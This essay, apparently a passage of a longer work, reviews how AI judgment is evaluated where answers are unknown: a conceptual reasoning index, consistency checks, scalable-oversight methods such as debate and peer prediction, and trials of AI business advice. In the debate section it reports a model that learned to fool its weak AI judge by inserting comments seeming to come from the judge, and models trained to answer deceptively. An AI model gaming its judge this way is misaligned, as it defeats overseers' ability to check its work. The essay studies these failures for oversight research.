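In August 2026 the same group combined LMCA with two other tests. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the following weights and estimated ceilings, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.

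| Test | What it measures | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Agreement with human ratings of critiques | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Consistency between a model's own answers | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Correct answers about decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6 (95% interval 71.5 to 75.7). Leading models' scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start to saturate around August 2027.

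DTBench separates the parts of a philosophical dispute that have definite answers from the parts that don't. It concerns situations like Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both.

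They can still agree on what a given theory recommends. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, whether or not it is right.

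According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers. Another 130 ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count towards the score. Random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right, and Fable 5 gets 98%. A high score is little evidence of a model's judgment on the questions that philosophers still dispute.

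### Why noise limits the score

According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Even a perfect judge of arguments would score about 85, because the human ratings contain unpredictable errors.

Suppose each expert rating is the critique's true quality plus random noise. If true quality has a correlation of 0.85 with one expert's ratings, it accounts for 0.85², or about 72%, of the variation in those ratings, and noise accounts for the rest. A second expert with the same amount of noise would have a correlation of only 0.72 with the first, because both sets of ratings contain noise. A perfect judge could therefore be identified because it would agree with an expert more closely than another expert does.

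This changes if the experts share a bias. Suppose true quality accounts for 60% of the variation, a shared bias for 12%, and each expert's own noise for 28%. Two experts' judgments would still correlate at 0.72, so researchers who assumed independent errors would again put the ceiling at 85. But the perfect judge would now score only √0.60 × 100, or about 77. A model that had also learned the bias could reach 85.

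A model could even score above the ceiling of 85 by learning the main rater's habits. If Cooper were consistently harsher than her colleagues on appeals to intuition, for example, a comparison between raters would count her harshness as noise, but a model could learn to predict it. Such a score would show that the model predicts Cooper's ratings very well, not that it judges arguments better than she does.

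In METR's November 2026 tests, Kinniment and colleagues had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models performed worse than people. This is consistent with the gap between Opus 5 and the ceiling of the index. But if the human level was based on agreement between people, their shared mistakes could explain part of the shortfall.

### Proving an error without an answer key

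Researchers can find some mistakes without asking an expert. The probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability that the first is true, because the first is true whenever both are. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that people have free will, and a second copy, which can't see that answer, gives a 50% chance that people have free will and that free will is compatible with every event having a prior cause. At least one of these answers is wrong.

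Changing both answers to 45% would improve the total Brier score, the squared error used for forecasts, whatever the truth about free will is.

| What is true | Total score with 40% and 50% | Total score with 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Only the first claim | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Not the first claim | 0.410 | 0.405 |

ACCoRD, the second part of the index, applies 18 kinds of consistency check to the probabilities and preferences that models give on conceptual questions. AI models wrote nearly 14,000 checks, but the index uses only the 567 that passed both automatic screening and the researchers' manual review. Cooper and colleagues think that if a model often contradicts itself on a set of questions, there is good reason to distrust its reasoning about them.

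Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for AI systems whose decisions people are not skilled enough to grade. One of their tests used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. They gave it pairs of positions that looked different but were equivalent under the rules. For example, when no pawns are left and neither side can castle, swapping left and right does not change who is winning. The engine was consistent most of the time, but it occasionally gave opposite verdicts on equivalent positions. Even a beginner can tell that at least one of those verdicts is wrong, without knowing which.

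The researchers also found contradictions outside chess. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records implied that a record would get worse, which can't happen. An AI system making bail decisions released one defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

A contradiction proves that a judge has made a mistake, but not that people judge better. The chess engine Leela would still beat any human who spotted its inconsistency. People also contradict themselves, like the clinicians who were less accurate than simple models of their own judgments. To compare an AI's consistency with people's, researchers would have to ask both the same questions.

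### Consistent but wrong

Passing every consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a model answers ten logically independent yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the model could be certain of any one of them without contradicting itself, but only one set is entirely correct.

Questions with closer logical connections rule out more sets of answers as inconsistent, but they cannot rule out any false theory that is coherent. A strict utilitarian would lie whenever lying did more good than harm, while a strict follower of Immanuel Kant would never lie. At least one of them is wrong, but both can answer every question about lying without contradicting themselves.

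Consistency in the use of concepts has the same limitation. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes an answer and when it later evaluates that answer. A model that misunderstands the concept the same way both times would count as consistent.

Training a model to avoid contradictions could make its answers worse. In the free will example, the model could also remove the contradiction by raising its first answer from 40% to 50%. If people don't have free will, its total Brier score would worsen from 0.41 to 0.50, even though its consistency score would improve.

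## Debate and peer prediction: a weaker judge scoring a stronger one

Consistency checks can prove that an AI has made a mistake, but they can't show which of two coherent answers is right. Debate and peer prediction are meant to do this even when the AI is more capable than its judge. In a debate, AI systems argue against each other and the judge picks a winner. Peer prediction uses a formula to score an answer by how well it helps predict others' answers.

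Researchers can test both methods on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. The judge answers with the method's help, and the researchers compare the result with the known answers. An early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant alone or people without it. Researchers hope that a method that works on such questions will also work where no one has the answers.

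### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning.

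"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with the choice of a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess this last point instead of everything about both places.

The method rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is provably true in some cases. Suppose a debater misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Her opponent picks a wrong one, she splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. The judge never has to count the primes, but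 the opponent must know which half's count is wrong.

In 2018, AI systems could not argue in ordinary language well enough to test debate, and few could reason better than a human judge. Irving and colleagues therefore used debaters that had more information than the judge. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

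### Questions about a text the judge can't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language. Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge couldn't read the story but saw the passages the debaters quoted, which a program had checked against the text. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with the adviser and 60% with neither.

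AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. The single adviser is a weak baseline, though, because it defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. If the adviser chose its own answers and was right on 90% of questions, the same judge would be right 90% of the time.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks. Debate beat the assigned adviser on all of them. It clearly beat an unaided judge only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and even then it did no better than letting the judge read the text. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over the unaided judge. Much of debate's earlier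 success may therefore have come from the evidence that debaters passed on. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism have mostly read the same arguments, so their case is closer to the tasks where everyone had the same information.

### When the judge sees everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results without hiding anything. In its experiment, one AI proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. For three of five pairings of models, the judge's macro-F1 score was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with a single adviser that chose its own answer. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

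In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by working through a counterexample. In one of the failed pairings, the judge usually checked answers when there was no critic, but mostly summarised the critic's opinion when there was one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument did not improve on the first critique, so in this setting a judge's skill at rating single critiques, which LMCA measures, may matter more than the debate itself.

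The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better this way, while two stronger ones did about 3% worse.

Google DeepMind has tested debate for its original purpose, training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. They used the true answers only to track progress. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% versus 72.6%) and stayed there. Training on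 the true answers instead reached 77.3%.

This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the answers can't tell when to stop training. But the stability depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe.

### Human judges with false beliefs

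In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned an adviser, and then chose again. AI models also served as judges. The table combines some of these results with those of Khan and colleagues. In all of these tests, random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

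| Test | Judge | With neither | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, debate group | 41.3% | – | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, adviser group | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | – | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | – | 78.9% |
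| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% | – |

People who read a debate improved by a statistically significant 16 points, but they ended up only slightly above chance. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Their final lead over the adviser group could also be luck. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it reliably leads people to the truth. Confidence was informative, since participants who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of all participants.

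Debaters can also win people over by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a prominent early claim to sway the judge. These devices moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average effect of such devices may be smaller. But a debater trained to win would also select devices that change verdicts.

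### How peer prediction scores an answer

In peer prediction, one participant's answer earns points if it helps a third party predict another participant's answer, so the method doesn't need a judge who can follow the arguments. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

For example, Alice and Bob each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and half of the correct answers are yes. Carol, who can't answer the questions, first gives Bob a 50% chance of saying yes. She knows that Alice and Bob agree 68% of the time, so after seeing Alice's answer she gives a 68% chance that Bob's is the same. Alice's score is the natural logarithm of Carol's new probability for Bob's actual answer, divided by her old one:

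- ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 if Bob gave the same answer
- ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 if he gave the other one

Alice's average score depends on how she answers.

| What Alice reports | Agreement with Bob | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 68% | 0.07 |
| A coin toss | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of what she believes | 32% | −0.21 |

Alice scores highest by being honest, even though nobody has checked any answers. But if Bob always reported the opposite of what he believed, Alice would score 0.07 by doing the same and −0.21 by being honest.

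Under the classic theorem about this method, no participant can gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour earns a higher score on average. The theorem holds when Carol reports her probabilities honestly and everyone has the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is still approximately the best policy when those beliefs differ, if the groups of participants and predictors are large and varied enough. Neither theorem rules out collusion.

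Alice also has little reason to report something that only she knows, because it won't help Carol predict Bob. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* raises this problem for a related method, which scores teams of superforecasters by how well they predict other teams' forecasts. This method can score forecasts that will never resolve, but it gives a team a reason to ignore evidence it expects the others to lack. The method's designers hope to avoid this by making the teams large and skilled, so that one team rarely knows something the others don't.

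### When the best judge is the one nobody predicts

Shared error does more damage. In the earlier example of experts with a blind spot on 20% of questions, two experts agree 86% of the time, but a perfect judge agrees with an expert 72% of the time. If Carol expects 86% agreement from everyone, an expert's average score is 0.28 and the perfect judge's is 0.04. The perfect judge could raise that to 0.40 by giving the experts' wrong answer whenever they share one. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement also fail in this case, but peer prediction also rewards judges for repeating the error.

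A variant of peer prediction tries to turn the perfect judge's disagreement into an advantage. In a presentation, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle from a 1982 American college entrance exam: how many full rotations does a circle of radius 1 make when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, but most people say three, and the exam's own answer was also wrong. Alice says four and predicts that Bob will say three. Bob says three and predicts that Alice will too. Only Alice's prediction is correct, so the method ranks her higher, and the person applying it doesn't need to know the answer.

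The idea is that people who understand a problem better can often see how others will go wrong. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) had used people's predictions of one another to find the most sophisticated answers in a group. But someone who knows the usual answer and rejects it for a bad reason would pass the test just as well as Alice. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who predicts honestly but answers at random would also pass. An AI trained on a field's writings can probably predict the experts' answers well, and if its own answers are hard to predict, it will rank above them whether it is right or wrong.

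### Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested their scoring method on about 37,000 questions with known answers, which they used only to check the results. They first trained a model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the model in Carol's role was about sixty times smaller. It worked less well to use that small model as an ordinary judge of the answers.

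The method did much worse where it is most needed. Across categories of mathematics questions, the correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. The results also depended on which models took part. With one model as Carol, honest answers scored higher when one of the four participants was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller model in that role, honest answers usually still scored higher.

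Other tests have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) reports better accuracy when models evaluate one another's answers, but only for factual questions. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested a related method that asks each participant to predict how the others will answer. Four language models judged 871 items of code, and every version of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. Liu notes that the method was designed for people who might answer strategically, but these models don't, and they share much of their training data. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary, a 2026 conference paper found that language models predict one another's answers better than they predict the truth, and that they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

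### From hidden answers to unknown ones

Relying on debate for a question nobody can answer assumes that the argument will end in something the judge can check. In the experiments, that could be a program's output or a quotation from a story. An argument about freedom may end in a comparison that some careful people find convincing and others don't, as happened with the LMCA raters. More rounds of debate may not resolve the disagreement.

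In most of these experiments, the researchers also assign the right answer to one of the debaters, so someone always defends it. Nobody can ensure this for an open question. In Khan and colleagues' test, human judges were right 88% of the time with debate. If a fifth of the debates had lacked the right answer and the judges had done equally well on the rest, they would have been right about 70% of the time. They might not have been able to tell from the debates which ones lacked it.

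The experiment by Elasky and colleagues comes closer to this situation because the critic was free to agree with the proposed answer. When the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a wrong answer, so both of the judge's advisers supported the same mistake. The proposer and critic were the same model, but using different models may not solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 within panels of a single model or closely related models. Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

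Researchers could test for shared error with questions that a whole field once got wrong, using debaters trained only on text from before the correction. The exponent of matrix multiplication would be a good question, since many experts expected 2 until OpenAI's models proved in November 2026 that it is 9/4. If the debaters could choose their answers, both might well defend 2, and the judge would have no reason to doubt them.

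## Business advice judged by profits

A shopkeeper can't look up whether she should cut prices, and following someone's advice won't tell her either. If she cuts prices in August and earns less in September, her profits might have fallen even further without the cut. Researchers therefore compare groups of owners instead of single decisions. They give randomly chosen owners access to an adviser and later compare their profits with those of the other owners. Without the adviser, two large random groups would have earned about the same on average, so a clear difference between them is probably due to the adviser.

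Judging business advice by profits doesn't require anyone to decide which advice was right. Advice that every consultant would reject gets full credit if it raises profits, so an error that experts share can't distort the result.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran such a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms. Half could send questions over WhatsApp to an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others received business guides, which owners rarely read. The researchers provided the guides so that both groups were offered help, because people sometimes report better results to please whoever helped them.

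Owners reported their profits and revenue in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began. Otis and colleagues combined these figures into one index, measured in standard deviations.

| Owners | Effect on the index | 95% interval | Approximate change in profits or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly −10% |
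| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The average effect and the gain among stronger businesses could both easily be due to chance. The difference between the two halves is harder to attribute to chance. Otis and colleagues had planned that comparison and two others in advance, and the difference remained significant after they corrected for all three comparisons (p = 0.03).

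The 2024 draft suggested that the split arose because weaker owners had asked about harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes it to which advice owners chose to follow, not to their questions or the AI's answers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions. About 53% of weaker owners with the AI adviser reported advertising or offering discounts, compared with 41% of those without it.

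### What the trial leaves open

The trial assigned access to the adviser at random, but the owners chose what to ask and which suggestions to follow. The trial therefore measures the effect of being offered the adviser. Roughly 15% of the owners offered it never asked a business question. If access did nothing for them, an average gain of 4% would mean a gain of about 4.7% for those who did ask one.

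The trial can't show whether weaker owners chose badly among sound suggestions. The discounts might have hurt any business that tried them, in which case the suggestion itself was bad. To find out, researchers would have to randomize which suggestions owners see, for instance by showing the discount idea to some owners and hiding it from others.

Another result doesn't fit well with the idea that weaker owners followed the AI too readily. When describing changes to their business, weaker owners with the AI adviser were hardly more likely to mention it than weaker owners without it. Among stronger owners, the difference was ten percentage points. This is only a hint, because people don't always say where an idea came from.

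The trial also doesn't compare the AI with a good human adviser, because no group had one. Otis and colleagues note that in other studies, in-person training raised profits by about 10%, and by about 15% when it included features such as mentoring. Those studies involved different owners in different places. Most didn't report results for weaker and stronger businesses separately, so human advice may produce a similar split.

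### The sample needed to detect a 5% gain

Profits vary so much between small businesses that a useful gain is easy to miss. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average profits at the usual 5% significance level. The number of owners they need in each group is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of profits and *d* is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting that difference.

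Kenyan owners without the AI adviser earned an average of 25,699 shillings a month during the trial, with a standard deviation of 27,924.

1. A 5% gain is 1,285 shillings.
2. The standard deviation is 21.7 times as large as that gain.
3. Squaring 21.7 gives about 472.
4. Multiplying by 2 × 2.8², or 15.68, gives about 7,400 owners per group.

The trial would need about 14,800 owners, 23 times as many as it had. By the same formula, a trial with 320 owners per group can reliably detect only gains of 24% or more.

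Adjusting for owners' earlier profits reduces the required sample. If profits before and during the trial have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which still leaves roughly 7,500 owners. Otis and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and pooled four surveys, but they acknowledge that their trial was too small to detect an average gain of 3% or 4%.

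It would be just as hard to test whether AI gives better advice than people. If human advisers raised profits by 10% and an AI raised them by 15%, researchers would again have to detect a difference of about 5%. Most training programmes cost hundreds of dollars per participant, so the human half of the trial alone would probably cost more than a million dollars.

Large companies can measure small effects more easily because they have many transactions to compare. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports short-run sales gains from several uses of AI at a large online retailer. Such experiments show whether a particular tool increases sales, which is a much narrower question than how to run a business.

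### Newer trials

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, found a larger effect in a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. They gave some of the firms information about how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average depends heavily on a few of them. The trial is good evidence that firms can increase their revenue by learning where to use AI. It doesn't test AI's business judgment, because the information came from the researchers rather than from an AI.

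*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial closer to the Kenyan one, in which half of 332 business owners in Kampala have access to an AI mentor. The outcomes include sales and profits, but the trial was still under way when its registration was last updated in June 2026. If profits vary as much as they did in Kenya, a simple comparison of the two groups could reliably detect only gains of at least about 33%, or 24% after the same adjustment for earlier profits.

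Researchers can use far fewer people if they measure something less variable than profits. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who had practised with an AI tool scored an average of 67.6% for their business plans, compared with 60.5% for 16 students who hadn't. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). But a plan's score may not predict whether the business would make money.

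### Investors' opinions of business plans

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, compared AI and human plans using investors' opinions. Entrepreneurs had submitted the ten human plans to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that funds and trains new companies. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of a rival plan. An AI corrected the grammar and spelling of the human plans so that language errors wouldn't give them away.

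The 250 evaluators, all with investment experience, rated the AI's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the entrepreneurs'. They recommended accepting 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans and about five percentage points more of the AI's. The AI's advantage in ratings came entirely from problems where the accelerator had rejected the entrepreneur. Where it had accepted the entrepreneur, the two plans were rated about the same. This pattern is uncertain because the study covered only ten problems. The evaluators also saw only plans, and Si and colleagues found that AI research ideas lost their advantage in ratings once people carried them out.

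In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average score from the three to five investors who had judged each plan. Individual investors' scores correlated with one another at only 0.25, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because averaging removes much of the noise in individual opinions. If investors' errors are independent, one investor's scores would correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four others, and a judge who perfectly captured what the investors have in common would reach about 0.76.

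GPT-3.5 therefore predicted the panel's opinion better than a typical investor would, though far from perfectly. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim didn't measure how the businesses performed, so their study doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 also judged the businesses better.

### Picking winners among past start-ups

A benchmark can avoid relying on investors' ratings by using companies whose outcomes are already known. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) contains profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. A model reads about a founder's education, jobs and earlier companies, then predicts whether the newest company succeeded. A company counts as successful if it was sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million from investors.

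Only about 1.9% of start-ups get that far, so Chen and colleagues raised the share in the benchmark to 9%. Of the founders GPT-4o picked, 29.1% had succeeded, 3.2 times the benchmark's base rate. Of leading venture-capital firms' picks, 5.6% succeed, 2.9 times the real base rate. Correcting for the different base rates slightly favours the model. If it kept the same rates of hits and false alarms among ordinary start-ups, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed.

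But the 5.6% reflects more than the firms' judgment. A leading firm gives companies money, contacts and a good reputation, which helps its own predictions come true. A company can also count as a success just by raising enough money, which depends on other investors' opinion of it. However, firms can invest only in founders who will accept their money, while a model can pick anyone in the dataset. The firms' help makes their judgment look better than it is, limited access makes it look worse, and the benchmark can't show which effect is larger.

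The scores are also unstable because successes are rare. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision, with 59.1% of its picks succeeding on average, but the published percentages imply that it picked only 42 of the 9,000 founders. Those picks included 24 of the 810 successes. A model judged on precision alone can score well by picking only the most obvious cases.

Human investors have even fewer successes to learn from. An investor who backs 50 companies and picks as well as the leading firms would average 2.8 successes, but has a 22% chance of getting one or none. Someone picking at random has a 7% chance of getting three or more. Either may wait eight years or longer for the result.

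Testing AI on past companies also risks leaking the answers, as it does in forecasting. Before Chen and colleagues made the profiles fully anonymous, an AI with web search could name 77% of a sample of successful founders. Afterwards it could name about 15%, and a model without web search could name 1.3%. GPT-4o's precision was 45.8% on the less anonymous profiles and 29.1% on the final ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that most of this difference came from the model recognising founders, although the original profiles also contained more useful detail.

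The remaining 1.3% would be about ten of the 810 successful founders. That would hardly affect a model that picks hundreds of people, but it could matter for one that picks 42. Removing names doesn't remove hindsight about industries either. The profiles still state the company's industry, and a model trained on recent text may have information about which industries produced huge companies in the 2010s, which an investor in 2012 had to guess.

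### Predictions about live projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided both leaked answers and investors' influence by using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. AI models and people read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers registered the predictions before the results were known.

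The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated 0.74 with the actual order. Rankings by three investors with business-school training had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45, and a ranking built from the choices of 346 managers reached 0.19. Gemini's lead over the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and the researchers identified Gemini as the best of about twenty models only after seeing the results. Several versions of GPT-5 scored nearly as well, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but their rankings were so similar that they hardly count as separate evidence.

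The result supports the claim that leading models outperform typical managers at this task. It is much weaker evidence about how they compare with the best human investors. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde point out that business has no equivalent of a world chess champion, so it isn't clear whom a model would have to beat.

How the humans rank against each other also depends on the measure. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and most of the money went to a few of them. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. The managers were worse than the best investor at ordering the whole list but better at finding the projects that mattered most to an investor. Several models did well on both measures.

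A project that raises a lot of money on Kickstarter may still lose money, because delivering it can cost more than it brings in. Predicting success is also a different skill from improving a business, so a model could rank all 30 projects perfectly and still be unable to identify what any of their founders should change.

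## Foreign policy, intelligence and military decisions

A government in a crisis makes one choice, and nobody sees what another choice would have led to. Researchers therefore can't test advice to governments the way they could test business advice, by giving it to randomly chosen shopkeepers. The outcome is also poor evidence of whether the government chose well, because chance can make a reckless policy succeed or bring war under a policy that avoids it nine times in ten.

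Suppose one adviser's recommendations avoid war in 90% of crises and another's in 80%. If each handles one crisis, they will have the same result 74% of the time, and the worse adviser will look better 8% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each would have to handle about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 196

comparable crises. Few countries have that many in a century.

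*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) describes two further obstacles. States hide their intentions and sometimes deliberately misrepresent them, so evaluators may never learn what a rival would have accepted. Governments also pursue several goals at once, such as security, legitimacy and political survival, and people who weigh these goals differently will disagree about which decision was good. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Seven used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Governments may have run other evaluations in secret.

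### Tetlock's study of political experts

Philip Tetlock scored political experts' forecasts instead of their advice. He could check a forecast by waiting, but to score advice he would have had to know what effect each policy had. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the project ran for almost 20 years. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or strengthening it.

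Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. An expert is well calibrated if the outcomes they give seven points out of ten happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the expert gives more points to outcomes that happen than to outcomes that don't. Both measures are necessary because an expert who always divides the points evenly among three equally common outcomes is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which one is more likely in a particular case.

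According to Cato Unbound, about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions, and the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says the major finding was serious overconfidence.

The study is strong evidence against trusting such experts' predictions, but weaker evidence against trusting their advice. A diplomat who can't predict whether a government will fall may still know which concession would get it to negotiate. Tetlock's later tournaments identified superforecasters, who predict much better, but didn't show whether they also give better advice. In a class published by Edge (2015), he said that tournaments were still at least two-thirds short of a mechanism that could guide policy with precision.

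### Grading the reasoning in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies often have to judge a report long before they know whether its conclusion is right, so they grade its reasoning. The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Van Gelder (2019) notes that nobody had published research on the reliability of the official rating scale before 2017, when his group began to study it.

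The group had fifteen raters grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Although the raters were trained, the reliability of a single rater was poor. Averaging several raters' scores raised reliability to good to excellent, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters.

A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If a single rater's scores have reliability *r*, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect consistency, the average of *k* raters has reliability

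*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between raters (*r*) is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of fifteen has a reliability of 0.91. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share, such as a preference for long reports.

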